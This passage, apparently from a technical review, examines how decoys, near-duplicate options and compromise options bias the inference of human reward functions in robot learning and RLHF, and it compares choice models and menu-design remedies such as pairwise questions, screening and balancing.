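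These errors can occasionally help. In one simulated case, most of the demonstrations stayed far from both objects, but two passed fairly close to one of them, along routes with many near-copies. The Boltzmann learner gave those two almost no weight and confidently inferred that the person wanted to avoid both objects, which was correct. The similarity-weighted learner gave them more weight and remained uncertain whether the person minded being near that object. If those two routes had instead had few near-copies, the Boltzmann learner would have been just as confident but wrong.

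Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. In one task they kept the mug close to the table, in another away from a laptop, and in the third away from themselves. Nobody knew these people's true rewards, so the researchers measured consistency instead of accuracy. A learner can't list every path an arm could take, so it compares a demonstration with a random sample of paths. A good method's results shouldn't depend much on which paths are in the sample.

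When the robot learned from one laptop demonstration at a time, the similarity-weighted model was more consistent than the Boltzmann rule if the sample had 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000. The similarity-weighted model had a similar advantage in the table task, but the pattern was less clear in the task of keeping the mug away from the person. When the robot combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. The researchers think this is because a few demonstrations with few near-copies dominated the Boltzmann inference every time, which would make it stable but not necessarily accurate.

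The machine must also know which candidate objectives look alike to the designer. Alice will see three copies if the screen shows bookings, but three different candidates if it shows penalties. Bobu and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem, in which simulated people judged similarity partly by features the robot didn't know about, such as a route's average position. The similarity-weighted learner still did better than the Boltzmann one, but they caution that it could do worse if the hidden features made every option look different to the person.

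### One concise answer and three informative ones

Language models are a second case. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually relies on the Boltzmann rule. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show that using this rule can reward the kind of answer that fewer people want.

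Suppose that 60% of people prefer one type of answer and 40% prefer another, and that nobody cares which answer of their favourite type they get. If a menu has two answers of the popular type and one of the other, 30% of people choose each popular answer and 40% choose the other. The reward model then scores the less popular type higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With one answer of each type, it would have scored the popular type higher by about 0.41. Adding the second popular answer therefore shifts the difference in scores by ln 2.

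Xu and colleagues prove that, in this simple setting and with enough data, the reversal happens when the share of people who prefer the popular type is smaller than that type's average share of the menu, counting only menus that contain both types. If a system writes the popular type 80% of the time, that average is 66% for menus of four and 70% for menus of five. For menus of two it is always 50%, so pairs don't cause the reversal. A system that mostly writes good candidates therefore puts them at a disadvantage on larger menus, because they split the vote.

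They also tested a real reward model on answers about whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. Another copy of GPT-4 played the annotators, instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked an informative answer about 70% of the time, whether the menu had one of each or one concise answer and three informative ones.

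After training on 800 pairs, the reward model almost always scored the informative answer higher, and it predicted about 70% of the choices in a separate test set. After training on 800 menus of four, it tended to score the concise answer higher and predicted fewer than half of the same test choices. The ln k rule predicts this reversal. The three informative answers share 70% of the picks, so each gets 23%, and a learner that compares this with 30% for the concise answer will infer that people prefer the concise one 56% of the time.

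The main results come from one question and simulated annotators, and the menus were deliberately lopsided. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can appear in a full-sized training system, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

Xu and colleagues explain the result with an example whose arithmetic needs a correction. An annotator picks the concise answer 2/5 of the time when there is one informative answer. They write that IIA would raise this to 2/3 when there are three. In fact IIA would lower it. The odds of the concise answer against each informative one would stay at 2 to 3, so its share would be

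2 / (2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 2/11

Suppose an annotator chooses among one concise answer and three informative ones, and treats the informative answers as interchangeable. The annotator picks the concise answer 2/5 of the time and each informative answer 1/5 of the time. A learner that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) expects the same 2 to 1 odds when the choice is between the concise answer and a single informative one. It therefore infers that the annotator would pick the concise answer 2/3 of the time, when the true figure is still 2/5.

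They suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons might be more robust, though it could have other flaws. In this example, the conversion doesn't help if each choice simply counts as a win over every other answer on the menu. The concise answer beats a given informative one on 2/5 of the menus and loses to it on 1/5, so the odds are still 2 to 1. Splitting up a choice among four answers is different from asking someone to choose between two.

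Inclusive learning methods, which are meant to reflect the whole range of people's preferences, fail even with real pairs. They treat a language model's probability of writing an answer as that answer's reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that can be phrased in 10 ways and the rest prefer one that can be phrased in N ways. With plenty of data, the model expresses the more popular idea with probability 15 / (15 + N). This matches the 60% of people who prefer it when N is 10, but falls to 13% when N is 100. Longer answers have more possible phrasings, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour them.

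### Two properties called IIA

Xu and colleagues criticize standard RLHF for assuming IIA, while Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, criticize it for violating IIA. Both are right because, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain, "IIA" refers to two different properties.

The property discussed so far is Luce's, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls a probabilistic formulation of IIA. It applies to choices from a menu. The economist Kenneth Arrow's version, from his work on voting, applies to how a group turns its members' rankings into one decision. It requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two.

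Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate Arrow's version with five people's favourite colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. With only red and blue to choose from, blue wins by three votes to two. Standard RLHF ranks options by how often they win across all the pairs, so adding green makes red the winner.

| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Average |
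|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | | 20% |

Adding a third colour puts red first, although nobody's preference between red and blue has changed. When researchers trained a small language model on simulated choices of this kind, RLHF made it answer "blue" almost every time with two colours and "red" almost every time with three. The model kept answering "blue" when they used a method based on maximal lotteries, a voting rule that selects the option that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one.

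Every choice in the colour example is between two options, so no third option could have swayed anyone. The reversal comes from fitting a single reward function to people who disagree. When Alice chooses alone, the only concern is whether her choices satisfy Luce's property. When several designers share one machine, their disagreement can also cause problems, and limiting menus to two candidates removes the influence of a third option but not the disagreement.

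Near-copies can make the group problem worse. A second green would raise red's average to 80% and leave blue's at 60%. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can noticeably change the reward function that the standard method fits to pairwise choices. Given enough comparisons from a single annotator who follows the Boltzmann rule, the method recovers the right rewards, so the problem again comes from disagreement between annotators.

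Procaccia and colleagues also give less weight to answers that resemble others. They weight each answer by the size of the region of possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies share a region. They tested this on descriptions of Paris, with GPT-4o-mini playing three kinds of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After they added near-copies to the data, the standard method gave its highest reward to art instead of romance, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. They designed the case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

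### Duplicates compared with decoys

If a designer fully ignores copies, even one extra copy causes a larger error than an average decoy (0.69 against 0.41). The gap widens as the menu grows, since ln k increases. Decoys don't seem to add up in the same way. *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces* found that two decoys worked better than one but further decoys weakened the effect.

The difference also matters in deployment. In the earlier example of one-night trips with overnight discounts of up to $6, three overnight copies on the training menu would make the learner book the wrong flight on 37% of trips, costing Alice an average of 40 cents a trip. The average decoy effect led to wrong bookings on 14% of trips and an average loss of 6 cents a trip.

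These figures are upper limits, and people's choices may shift by much less. In the five studies that tested all three context effects, the average similarity effect was about 0.09, far below the 0.69 that two interchangeable options would give. The similar options in those studies still differed in ways that people could care about, and some people are drawn towards a similar option instead of splitting their picks. The routes around the obstacle were much closer to exact copies and produced a shift much closer to the limit, but that was one small experiment. For candidates that lead to exactly the same behaviour, ln k seems a reasonable first guess, but it is probably far too high for candidates that are merely similar.

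Duplicates and decoys also bias the inference in opposite directions, even though a second $6 overnight flight and a $7 decoy differ by only a dollar. The direction of the error depends on whether Alice notices and cares about the difference. When she compares robot videos, one candidate may be only slightly clumsier than another, and the machine often won't have the information to determine whether she saw it as a copy or an inferior version.

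Correcting for similar options can therefore worsen the error caused by decoys. The similarity-weighted model predicts that adding any similar option will reduce how often the $6 flight is chosen, even if the added option is plainly worse. If the machine gives the $7 decoy a similarity of 0.5 to the $6 flight, the model predicts that the log odds of choosing the $6 flight over the daytime one will fall by 0.41. If the decoy instead raises them by 0.41, the prediction is off by 0.82, twice the error under the plain Boltzmann rule.

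## Can a better model of human choice correct the inference?

A better model can correct the inference if it includes the right context shift (δ) for this designer and this menu. Several kinds of model can represent such shifts, and they often predict people's choices better than the Boltzmann rule. Finding δ is harder, because one designer answers too few questions to determine it, and an estimate based on other people will be wrong for some designers.

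### Errors that similar options share

The oldest alternatives keep the Boltzmann rule's picture of a person who perceives each option's value with some error and takes whichever looks best. They let similar options share part of the error, as they would if Alice misjudged the misery of all overnight flights together. Economists call models of this kind random-utility models. One of them, the nested logit, sorts the options into groups called nests, such as day and night:

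P(i) ∝ exp(β · v(i) / λ) × N(i)^(λ − 1)

N(i) = the sum of exp(β · v(j) / λ) over every option j in i's nest, including i itself

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the formula is the Boltzmann rule. As λ falls towards 0, a nest of identical copies counts more nearly as a single option. With k copies of one flight on the menu, the log odds of a lone alternative over any one copy rise by (1 − λ) × ln k. When Bobu and colleagues put three good routes on one side of an obstacle, the log odds shifted by about 0.83, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.24.

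The nested logit also helps with decoys that nobody picks. With β at 0.5 per dollar and both overnight flights in one nest with λ at 0.24, it predicts 12 picks of the $7 flight for every 100 of the $6 flight. The Boltzmann rule predicts 61.

The correlated probit gives the errors a joint normal distribution instead. It has no simple formula for large menus, but for two options

P(a over b) = Φ([v(a) − v(b)] / s), where s² = σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρ · σ(a) · σ(b)

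Φ is the cumulative normal curve, σ is the typical size of each error, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If Alice's errors were typically $2 and independent, she would pick the $6 overnight flight over the $7 one only 64% of the time. If ρ were 0.95 instead, most of the error would cancel and she would pick it 94% of the time.

Neither model can produce a proper decoy effect. *Decision Forest* (2019) points out that the effect is inconsistent with every random-utility model. The reason is that if adding the $7 flight leaves Alice's impressions of the other two unchanged, the new flight can only take picks away from them. Suppose the $6 and $8 flights start at 50% each and the decoy gets 2% of the picks, about as many as in the 1982 experiments. At best, the decoy takes them all from the $8 flight. The odds are then 50 to 48, which gives a δ of 0.04, a tenth of the average in the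 large registered report.

### Weights that change with the menu

To represent decoys, a model has to let the menu change how much an option appeals to the person. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, do this by letting the weight of each feature depend on the average features of the menu. Their linear context logit is

P(i) ∝ exp([w + A · m] · x(i))

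Here x(i) is the list of option i's features, m is the average of those lists over the menu, and w is the list of the person's ordinary weights. The table A gives how much each feature's average shifts each weight. If A is all zeros, the model is the Boltzmann rule applied to a weighted sum of features.

The $6 overnight and $8 daytime flights average $7. Adding the $7 overnight decoy leaves that average unchanged but raises the share of overnight flights from one half to two thirds. In this model, the whole decoy effect must therefore come from that increase of one sixth. An entry of about 2.5 in A, linking the overnight share to the overnight weight, would reproduce a δ of 0.41.

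The model doesn't account for dominance, though. It predicts almost the same shift from an overnight flight at $5.99 as from one at $6.01, although the $6 flight dominates only the second. It also can't fully represent the compromise effect. Within any one menu, it is still a Boltzmann rule with a weighted sum, so an option exactly halfway between two others can never get more than a third of the picks. The middle of Simonson's three calculators was exactly halfway and got 45%.

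Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to seven sets of people's choices. It fitted significantly better than the Boltzmann rule for sushi, hotel bookings, alternative-fuel cars and one version of a data set on voting districts, but not for the other version or for two other sets of car choices. The probability it gave to a typical actual choice was about 15% higher than under the Boltzmann rule for the alternative-fuel cars, but less than 1% higher for the hotels. A mixture of Boltzmann choosers with different tastes, which can imitate any random-utility model if it has enough types, achieved about a seventh of the gain for the cars and a quarter for the hotels.

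The hotel data also show how easily other patterns can be mistaken for context effects. People picked more expensive hotels from lists with high star ratings, but this may be because people willing to spend more search for better hotels. The voting-district data have a different problem, because every menu had only two options. With two options, the model's extra term can reduce to the difference between two nonlinear scores, one for each option. Some of the improvement may therefore come from allowing nonlinear values, without any context effect.

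### Adjustments for each rival, each pair and so on

A more general approach starts with an option's own value and adds an adjustment for each rival on the menu, then for each pair of rivals, and so on:

u(i) = v(i) + Σ a(i; j) + Σ a(i; j, k) + …

The person picks option i with probability proportional to exp(u(i)). With enough terms, the formula can represent any pattern of choices in which every option has some chance of being picked. For six options, the Boltzmann rule has 5 free parameters, the version with single rivals has 29, and the full version has 129.

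The model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) includes only the adjustments due to single rivals. On surveys of 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco, it predicted held-out choices better than the Boltzmann rule or a mixture of Boltzmann choosers. *DeepHalo* instead uses a neural network to compute the adjustments from the options' features. Each layer of the basic design adds one order of interaction, so a researcher can limit the size of the groups of rivals the model considers. Including only single rivals and pairs predicted the shopping trips almost as well as including every order, with an average prediction error of 1.5339 compared with 1.5331.

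*DeepHalo* predicted new choices better than all eight rival models on two larger data sets, but much of its improvement over the Boltzmann rule came from flexible values. A neural random-utility model without context effects achieved about four fifths of that improvement for trips in London, and the best model without context effects achieved about half for hotel bookings on Expedia.

### Why one menu can't reveal δ

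Suppose a designer sees the menu with the $7 decoy many times, and 60% of the picks that go to either original flight go to the $6 one. Write g for the value gap in favour of the $6 flight. The learner then knows only that

β · g + δ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

With β at 0.5 per dollar, the $6 flight may be worth 81 cents more to the designer, or it may be worth nothing more and the decoy may account for the entire 0.405. Further picks from the same menu make the 0.405 more precise but don't show how much of it comes from the flight's value and how much from the decoy.

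A second menu without the decoy can split it. If the designer picks each flight 50% of the time there, β · g is zero, and

δ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) − ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.405

Measuring this δ is useful only if the learner can apply it to other menus, because the menu of two already gives the value gap. Applying it to other menus requires a model of how δ depends on what the menu contains.

A model that adjusts an option's appeal for each rival on the menu needs data from menus of different sizes. Seshadri and colleagues prove that menus of a single size cannot determine these adjustments, however many answers the learner collects. In their example, people pick from three options 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The Boltzmann rule implies odds of 8 to 1 when only the first two are offered, but once the model allows adjustments, any odds would fit. Active Inverse Reward Design fills every menu to the same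 size, so one of its sessions could not identify this model.

The linear context logit assumes that options with the same features have the same effect, so a learner can fit it using menus that are all the same size. The menus must have different average features, and the learner needs at least one more such menu than there are features. With the 20 features in the simulated shopping problems, the learner must estimate 420 numbers. A menu of five options gives at most four independent log odds, so the learner would need at least 105 different menus, with enough answers to each to measure how often each option is chosen.

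### Too few answers from one designer

Estimating even a single δ takes more answers than a designer is likely to give. Suppose Alice answers 20 questions, ten with the decoy and ten without. The estimate of δ has a standard error of about 0.9, so an estimate of 0.405 would be compatible with true values from about −1.4 to 2.2. Detecting a shift of 0.405 with 80% probability would take about 390 answers on each menu.

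According to the registered report by Hasan and colleagues, reliably detecting a relative share of the target of 0.58 takes roughly 900 choices per condition, and those choices measure only the average effect across people.

More flexible models need still more data, and with too little they can show effects that don't exist. Seshadri and colleagues simulated people who followed the Boltzmann rule exactly and tested whether the data refuted it. A test based on single rivals wrongly rejected the rule slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should. A test based on the full model, with every order of interaction, wrongly rejected it far too often in small and medium samples, even with only six options.

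So the learner has to take most of δ from other people. Suppose earlier studies suggest that δ averages 0.4 across designers, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Alice's 20 answers then deserve only about 10% of the weight:

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.10

If the designer's own answers pointed to a δ of 1.0, the combined estimate would rise only from 0.4 to 0.46. The learner would be relying almost entirely on how other people chose, and so far those people have been choosing things like highlighters and apartments, not reward functions.

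People also differ a great deal. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people picked the target 52% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 38% to 68%, or from about −0.5 to 0.75 in log odds. Some of that spread is chance, but seven people differed significantly from 50%, when chance alone would produce about two, and two of the seven showed the opposite of a decoy effect. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the attributes partly explain why decoys reverse some people's choices and not others'. A learner could use Alice's ranking to improve its guess about δ, but her ranking is part of what it is trying to infer.

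### Correcting for an effect that isn't there

If the learner subtracts an assumed shift δ₀ when the real one is δ, its estimate of the value gap becomes

ĝ = g + (δ − δ₀) / β

If a designer ignores decoys, subtracting 0.405 makes the $6 flight look 81 cents worse than it is, an error as large as the one from ignoring a real shift of that size. If Alice were such a designer, the learner would estimate her dislike of overnight flights at $3.81 instead of $3. If decoys made their targets less attractive to her, as they did with the logos and signs, the estimate would be about $4.61, and the error would be twice as large as with no correction.

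Subtracting δ₀ brings the estimate closer to the truth only when the real shift is more than half of δ₀. The average δ in *Attraction to similar options* was about 0.08. For someone with that shift, subtracting a δ₀ of 0.41 would make the error four times as large.

A correction can still be worthwhile across many designers. Suppose their shifts in log odds follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Subtracting 0.3 for every designer cuts the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, although it increases the error for about 35% of them. This only works if the mean is right for designers.

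### Averaging over possible shifts

The learner doesn't have to commit to one δ. It can consider many values at once and weight each by its probability:

P(picks a | g) = the sum over δ of P(δ) / [1 + exp(−(β · g + δ))]

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) takes this approach to other biases, such as false beliefs and impatience. The paper warns that treating systematic deviations as unstructured errors can lead to mistaken inferences. Its method assigns a probability to each possible explanation of a choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) similarly suggests treating some kinds of irrationality as hidden variables that affect a person's answers.

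Averaging over the decoy's possible effects makes each answer weaker evidence. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the target being better or worse, with log odds of 1 or −1 that it is picked, and the decoy is equally likely to raise or lower those log odds by 0.8. After the target is picked once, the learner assigns a 70% probability to the target being better, compared with 73% if it had ignored the decoy. Lowering β by about 13% would have the same effect on the inference from that one answer.

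Over many answers, averaging and lowering β lead to different conclusions. For example, two designers might both pick the $6 flight 60% of the time on the decoy menu. One is indifferent between the flights, and the decoy sways her by 0.405. The other ignores decoys and values the $6 flight at 81 cents more. The table shows the estimated gap after a very large number of answers, when the real β is 0.5.

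| Method | Estimated gap | Error for the swayed designer | Error for the other designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore δ | $0.81 | $0.81 too high | none |
| Ignore δ and halve β | $1.62 | $1.62 too high | $0.81 too high |
| Subtract 0.405 | $0.00 | none | $0.81 too low |
| Average over δ, with mean 0.405 and standard deviation 0.3 | $0.00, give or take $0.60 | none | $0.81 too low, but the learner still considers $0.81 plausible |

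A learner with a low β becomes certain more slowly, but it ends up just as certain and, in this case, further from the truth. Averaging over δ leaves 60 cents of uncertainty that no number of answers from the same menu can remove. This uncertainty is accurate, since those answers can't distinguish the two designers. A cautious planner like the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used could take it into account.

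A learner that averages over δ has to treat it as a lasting feature of the designer or the menu. If the learner assumed a new random δ for each answer, it would expect the errors to cancel as answers accumulated and would become overconfident again.

### Do these models recover what people want?

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. They started from the theory by Howes and colleagues in which a person combines noisy estimates of each option's value with noisy comparisons between attributes. Computing the theory's predictions exactly is impractical, so they trained neural networks to approximate them. They compared this noisy-comparison model with the Boltzmann rule, the linear context logit and a combination of the two context models. In all the models, value was a weighted sum of features.

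The hotel menus had three options each and were designed to produce the decoy, compromise and similarity effects. People also judged which of two voting districts was more compact, chose among six cars, and ranked three properties by value for money. The table's first four columns of figures give each model's total error in predicting held-out choices, so lower is better. For the last column, De Peuter and colleagues used the values inferred from the district choices to rank other sets of districts, then compared those rankings with ones people had given separately. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

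| Model | Hotels | Districts | Cars | Properties | Agreement with district rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | 573 | 3,432 | 7,414 | 103,669 | 0.16 |
| Linear context logit | 553 | 3,305 | 7,290 | 100,683 | 0.29 |
| Noisy comparisons | 536 | 3,371 | 7,322 | 100,450 | 0.62 |
| Combination | 536 | 3,276 | 7,345 | 99,147 | 0.53 |

The last column matters most for reward learning, because a machine has to act on the designer's values in situations without a menu. The linear context logit predicted the district choices better than the noisy-comparison model did, but its inferred values agreed with the rankings less than half as well. A model can evidently predict choices well while attributing to context what is really due to value. De Peuter and colleagues also report that they had to restrain the context terms to get values consistent with the rankings, either by penalising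 large terms or by using prior knowledge.

The district choices were all between two options, so the improvement from 0.16 to 0.62 can't have come from correcting for the effect of a third. The hotel menus tested context effects directly, but without a separate record of what the participants wanted. The results support using a more realistic model of choice, but they don't show that it removes the error caused by a decoy.

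De Peuter and colleagues also tested short sessions. The property study had between 530 and 1,060 answers from each person, and for 75 of these people, each model selected 25 questions and was given the recorded answers. After the first answer, the noisy-comparison model and the combination always predicted the remaining answers better than the Boltzmann rule or the linear context logit did. The noisy-comparison model already includes several context effects, whereas the linear context logit has to learn all of them from data. For a session of about 20 questions, building the right effects into the model therefore looks much more promising than having it learn them.

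In another test, simulated designers chose among candidate designs for the front of a car, trading off three objectives. The software could recommend good designs after about ten questions. The simulated designers followed the same model of choice that the software used, so the test shows only that the method works when that model is right. The neural network also handles only menus of a fixed size.

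No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a model of menu effects improves what a machine learns from a real designer's choice of objective. *DeepHalo* tested how well its model predicted choices, but not whether the model recovered values. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains language models on choices from larger menus, but the options are a language model's answers, not objectives. One of its two choice models, the multinomial logit, is the same as the Boltzmann rule, and the other is based on rankings. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), "context" means the machine's surroundings, and the simulated people choose between two options according to the Boltzmann rule.

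Asking only about pairs would avoid the need to model third options. But according to a result reviewed in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), when several people give the answers, comparisons between two options can't reveal the hidden types among them, and rankings of three or more are necessary. A learner that has to tell different kinds of designer apart may therefore need the larger menus on which context effects arise.

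## Can the menu be built so that the bias shrinks or cancels?

A machine that composes its own menus doesn't have to estimate the context shift (δ) if it can design questions for which the shift is small or opposite shifts cancel out. Several changes to the questions are meant to do this, but each takes more of the designer's time or gives the machine less information, and some introduce new biases.

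### Two candidates at a time

The simplest remedy is to show only two candidates. A pair can't contain a decoy for one of its members, a middle option or an extra copy, so all three context effects disappear. But a designer who answers 20 questions in a row remembers the earlier ones, and those can act as context too. One form of this effect is called background contrast.

Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context*, had students choose between a computer with 640K of memory for $1,000 and one with 720K for $1,200. Half the students had just chosen from a pair in which extra memory cost much more, and the other half from a pair in which it cost much less. Among those who had seen the higher price for memory, 62% chose the 720K computer, compared with 32% of those who had seen the lower price. The difference in log odds is 1.24, about three times the average decoy effect.

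In a second experiment, students chose between gifts of cash and coupons for books or music, and one student actually received the gift they had picked. The last questions offered an extra coupon for every $10 of cash given up. When earlier gifts had traded coupons at $5 each, 73% chose the gifts with more cash, compared with 47% when the earlier rate was $15. In the memory experiment, a buyer might reasonably learn from the first pair what memory usually costs. That explanation doesn't work here, because how much a student likes books compared with cash shouldn't depend on an exchange rate that no longer applies.

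*Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* (Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in a much larger experiment, in which 2,391 people chose between a three-star hotel in Montreal at $129 and a four-star one at $159. Among those who saw this pair first, 45.6% chose the more expensive hotel. The share was 38.2% among people who had just seen a pair of Toronto hotels priced only $5 apart, and 66.7% among those whose Toronto hotels were $150 apart. These are shifts of −0.30 and +0.87 in log odds, so an even mix of the two Toronto pairs would still leave an average shift of about 0.28 toward the more expensive hotel.

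A safer approach is to keep the exchange rates in consecutive questions close together. If Alice has just refused to pay $10 to avoid a night in the air, $2 will look like a bargain, but it should look fairly ordinary after a question about $2.50. The rates already tend to converge as the machine's estimate narrows. But no experiment here shows how fast the contrast fades as the rates get closer.

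Even when the subject changes between questions, one answer can influence the next. In another experiment by Donkers and colleagues, 45.1% of people chose a luxury rental car after a question in which nearly everyone took a four-star hotel for an extra $5, compared with 31.6% when the car question came first. The researchers think people infer from their first choice that they care about quality. So if Alice chooses to pay for comfort in an easy question, she could favor comfort more in the next one.

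The evidence is weaker for options that aren't described by numbers. In *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett (2018) tried to reverse people's choices between two average paintings by pairing each with better or worse paintings before asking people to choose again. They got extra reversals only when those pairings had pushed people's choices in the intended direction.

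### What small menus cost

Mindermann and colleagues compared menu sizes by measuring regret in new environments after each question. When menus were composed at random, larger menus did better on the first question. After as few as five questions, small menus overtook ordinary inverse reward design, which offers every proxy at once. Small menus ended with much lower regret because they also reveal how the worse behaviours compare with each other.

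Cumulative regret, the sum of the regrets after every question, gave a different ranking. Larger menus substantially reduced cumulative regret when the machine actively selected its menus, so a designer who needs a usable machine early has a reason to prefer them. But this comparison uses the admittedly unrealistic assumption that people answer large menus as well as small ones, and it leaves out context effects.

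Mindermann and colleagues suggest that future research could start with large menus and move to small ones. Switching to pairs before the options become nearly tied would also reduce context effects, because a third option biases close choices the most. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Counting questions also overstates how much extra work pairs take. To find the best of five candidates, Alice could compare two, keep the winner, compare it with the next, and so on. She would answer four questions instead of one, but if she remembers the winner, she still watches only five videos. The machine also gets four separate results, although one careless early answer could eliminate the best candidate.

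### Screening out decoys and copies

If menus have three or more candidates, the machine can keep decoys and copies off them. *Avoiding Undesired Choices Using Intelligent Adaptive Systems* (Konigsberg, 2014) proposed adapting the set of items that users see, to avoid reversals caused by relations between the items. Active Inverse Reward Design could screen out decoys and copies without further planning, because it already computes and stores sample behaviour for every candidate in its pool.

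With f_i(a) again as the average amount of attribute i that candidate a delivers, let s_i be +1 if the designer wants more of that attribute and −1 if she wants less. Then a dominates b if

s_i · [f_i(a) − f_i(b)] ≥ 0 for every attribute i, and > 0 for at least one

To find copies, the machine can compare what the two behaviours are worth under a broad sample of possible true rewards r. It treats a and b as the same if

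β · |V(a, r) − V(b, r)| < 0.1 for every r in the sample

With β at 0.5 per dollar, this merges behaviours that never differ by more than 20 cents in value. The threshold of 0.1 is a judgement, set well below an average decoy effect. Beside the $6 overnight flight, a $7 overnight flight fails the first test and a second $6 flight fails the second. An otherwise identical flight at $6.10 fails both, so the tests don't require knowing whether Alice would see it as a copy or as an inferior version, as a statistical correction would.

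Merging copies loses almost no information. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the machine can discard many candidates and still keep most of the possible behaviours.

Removing dominated candidates is harder because it requires the signs s_i, and in those simulations the machine started with no information about whether any feature was good or bad. Alice can settle some signs in seconds, such as whether cheaper is better, but others may have no general answer. It would be a mistake to infer the missing signs from the machine's current estimate of her goal, because if a decoy had already distorted that estimate, the screen would remove the candidates that could correct it.

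The test for dominance should also cover the attributes Alice will actually compare. With 100 flights and 20 random attributes, hardly any flight dominates another on all 20. But if she looks only at price and hour, on average about five of the 100 are undominated. The machine doesn't need to discard the other 95, because a decoy affects her choice only when its target is on the same menu. It can keep the whole pool and reject menus that contain a dominated pair. About one in 120 menus of five would pass, which leaves about 630,000 of the 75 million.

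None of this removes middle options, which are neither dominated nor copies. Screening on two attributes makes them more common. Among three flights with random prices and hours, one is in the middle of a clear trade-off about a sixth of the time, but after screening, one always is. The machine can avoid this by offering candidates in pairs, or by finding three that also differ on a third attribute, with each best on one attribute, worst on another and in the middle on the remaining one.

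The field evidence for screening is weak. In the supermarket data, Devine and colleagues found no bias toward either of two wines when neither dominated the average of the rest, but they had selected pairs of roughly equal popularity.

### Balancing what remains

Balancing keeps third options but makes them help each candidate equally often. Suppose the true gap between candidates A and B is −0.2 in log odds, so the designer slightly prefers B, and a decoy shifts the log odds by 0.405 towards its target.

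| Menu | Log odds of A over B | Share choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and a decoy for A | −0.2 + 0.405 = 0.205 | 55.1% |
| A, B and a decoy for B | −0.2 − 0.405 = −0.605 | 35.3% |
| Average of the two shares | | 45.2% |

A context-blind learner that saw only the first menu would conclude that the designer prefers A. If it sees both menus equally often, its estimate is

ln(0.452 / 0.548) ≈ −0.19

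That is almost the true gap. It differs slightly because the learner averages shares, which don't change in proportion to log odds. With shifts of 1.5, the estimate would shrink to −0.12 but keep the right sign. Balancing also works when the learner treats the fact that nobody picks the decoys as evidence. If each decoy is worth $1 less than its target and β is 0.5, the estimate is about −0.20.

This doesn't require knowing the size of δ, but the two shifts must be equal in size. If A's decoy added 0.6 and B's subtracted only 0.2, the two shares would average exactly 50%, and the average would not show the designer's preference. In general, a bias of about half the difference between the two shifts remains.

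Decoys often shift choices by unequal amounts. *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995) reports a meta-analysis in which decoys usually raised the shares of higher-quality brands but not of lower-quality ones. Heath and Chatterjee's own experiment found the same pattern in one population and the reverse in another, so the machine can't easily predict which candidate will keep an advantage. On larger menus, the number of decoys can also be misleading. *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces* reports that compromise options stopped decoys from promoting the middle option.

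Balancing may be most useful for compromise effects, since screening can't remove them. The machine would show the $6 and $8 flights once with a $10 flight and once with a $4 flight, so that each is the middle option once. The bias would again cancel only partly, because the compromise effect seems to be stronger when the added option is high-quality.

This takes at least two menus for each comparison, unless the machine balances across different comparisons. Deliberately alternating which candidate gets the decoy avoids the average shift of about 0.09 that deciding by coin toss would typically leave over 20 menus. If a decoy has to stay on the menu, the machine can also put the competitor between the decoy and its target, which weakened the effect in the registered report but did not remove it.

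### Asking again

The machine could also repeat a question with a different third option and see whether the answer changes, but a single repeat gives very little information about δ. With the gap of −0.2 from the last example, a designer who ignores decoys would give two different answers 49.5% of the time because she is nearly indifferent, compared with 51.5% for a designer whom decoys shift by 0.405.

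The direction of the change is more informative. The swayed designer follows the decoys, picking A beside A's decoy and B beside B's, in 36% of repeats, and goes against them in 16%. In 20 repeats, that is about seven changes that follow the decoys and three that go against them, a split that chance alone produces fairly often. She may also remember her first answer and stick to it, in which case her consistency doesn't show that the decoy had no effect.

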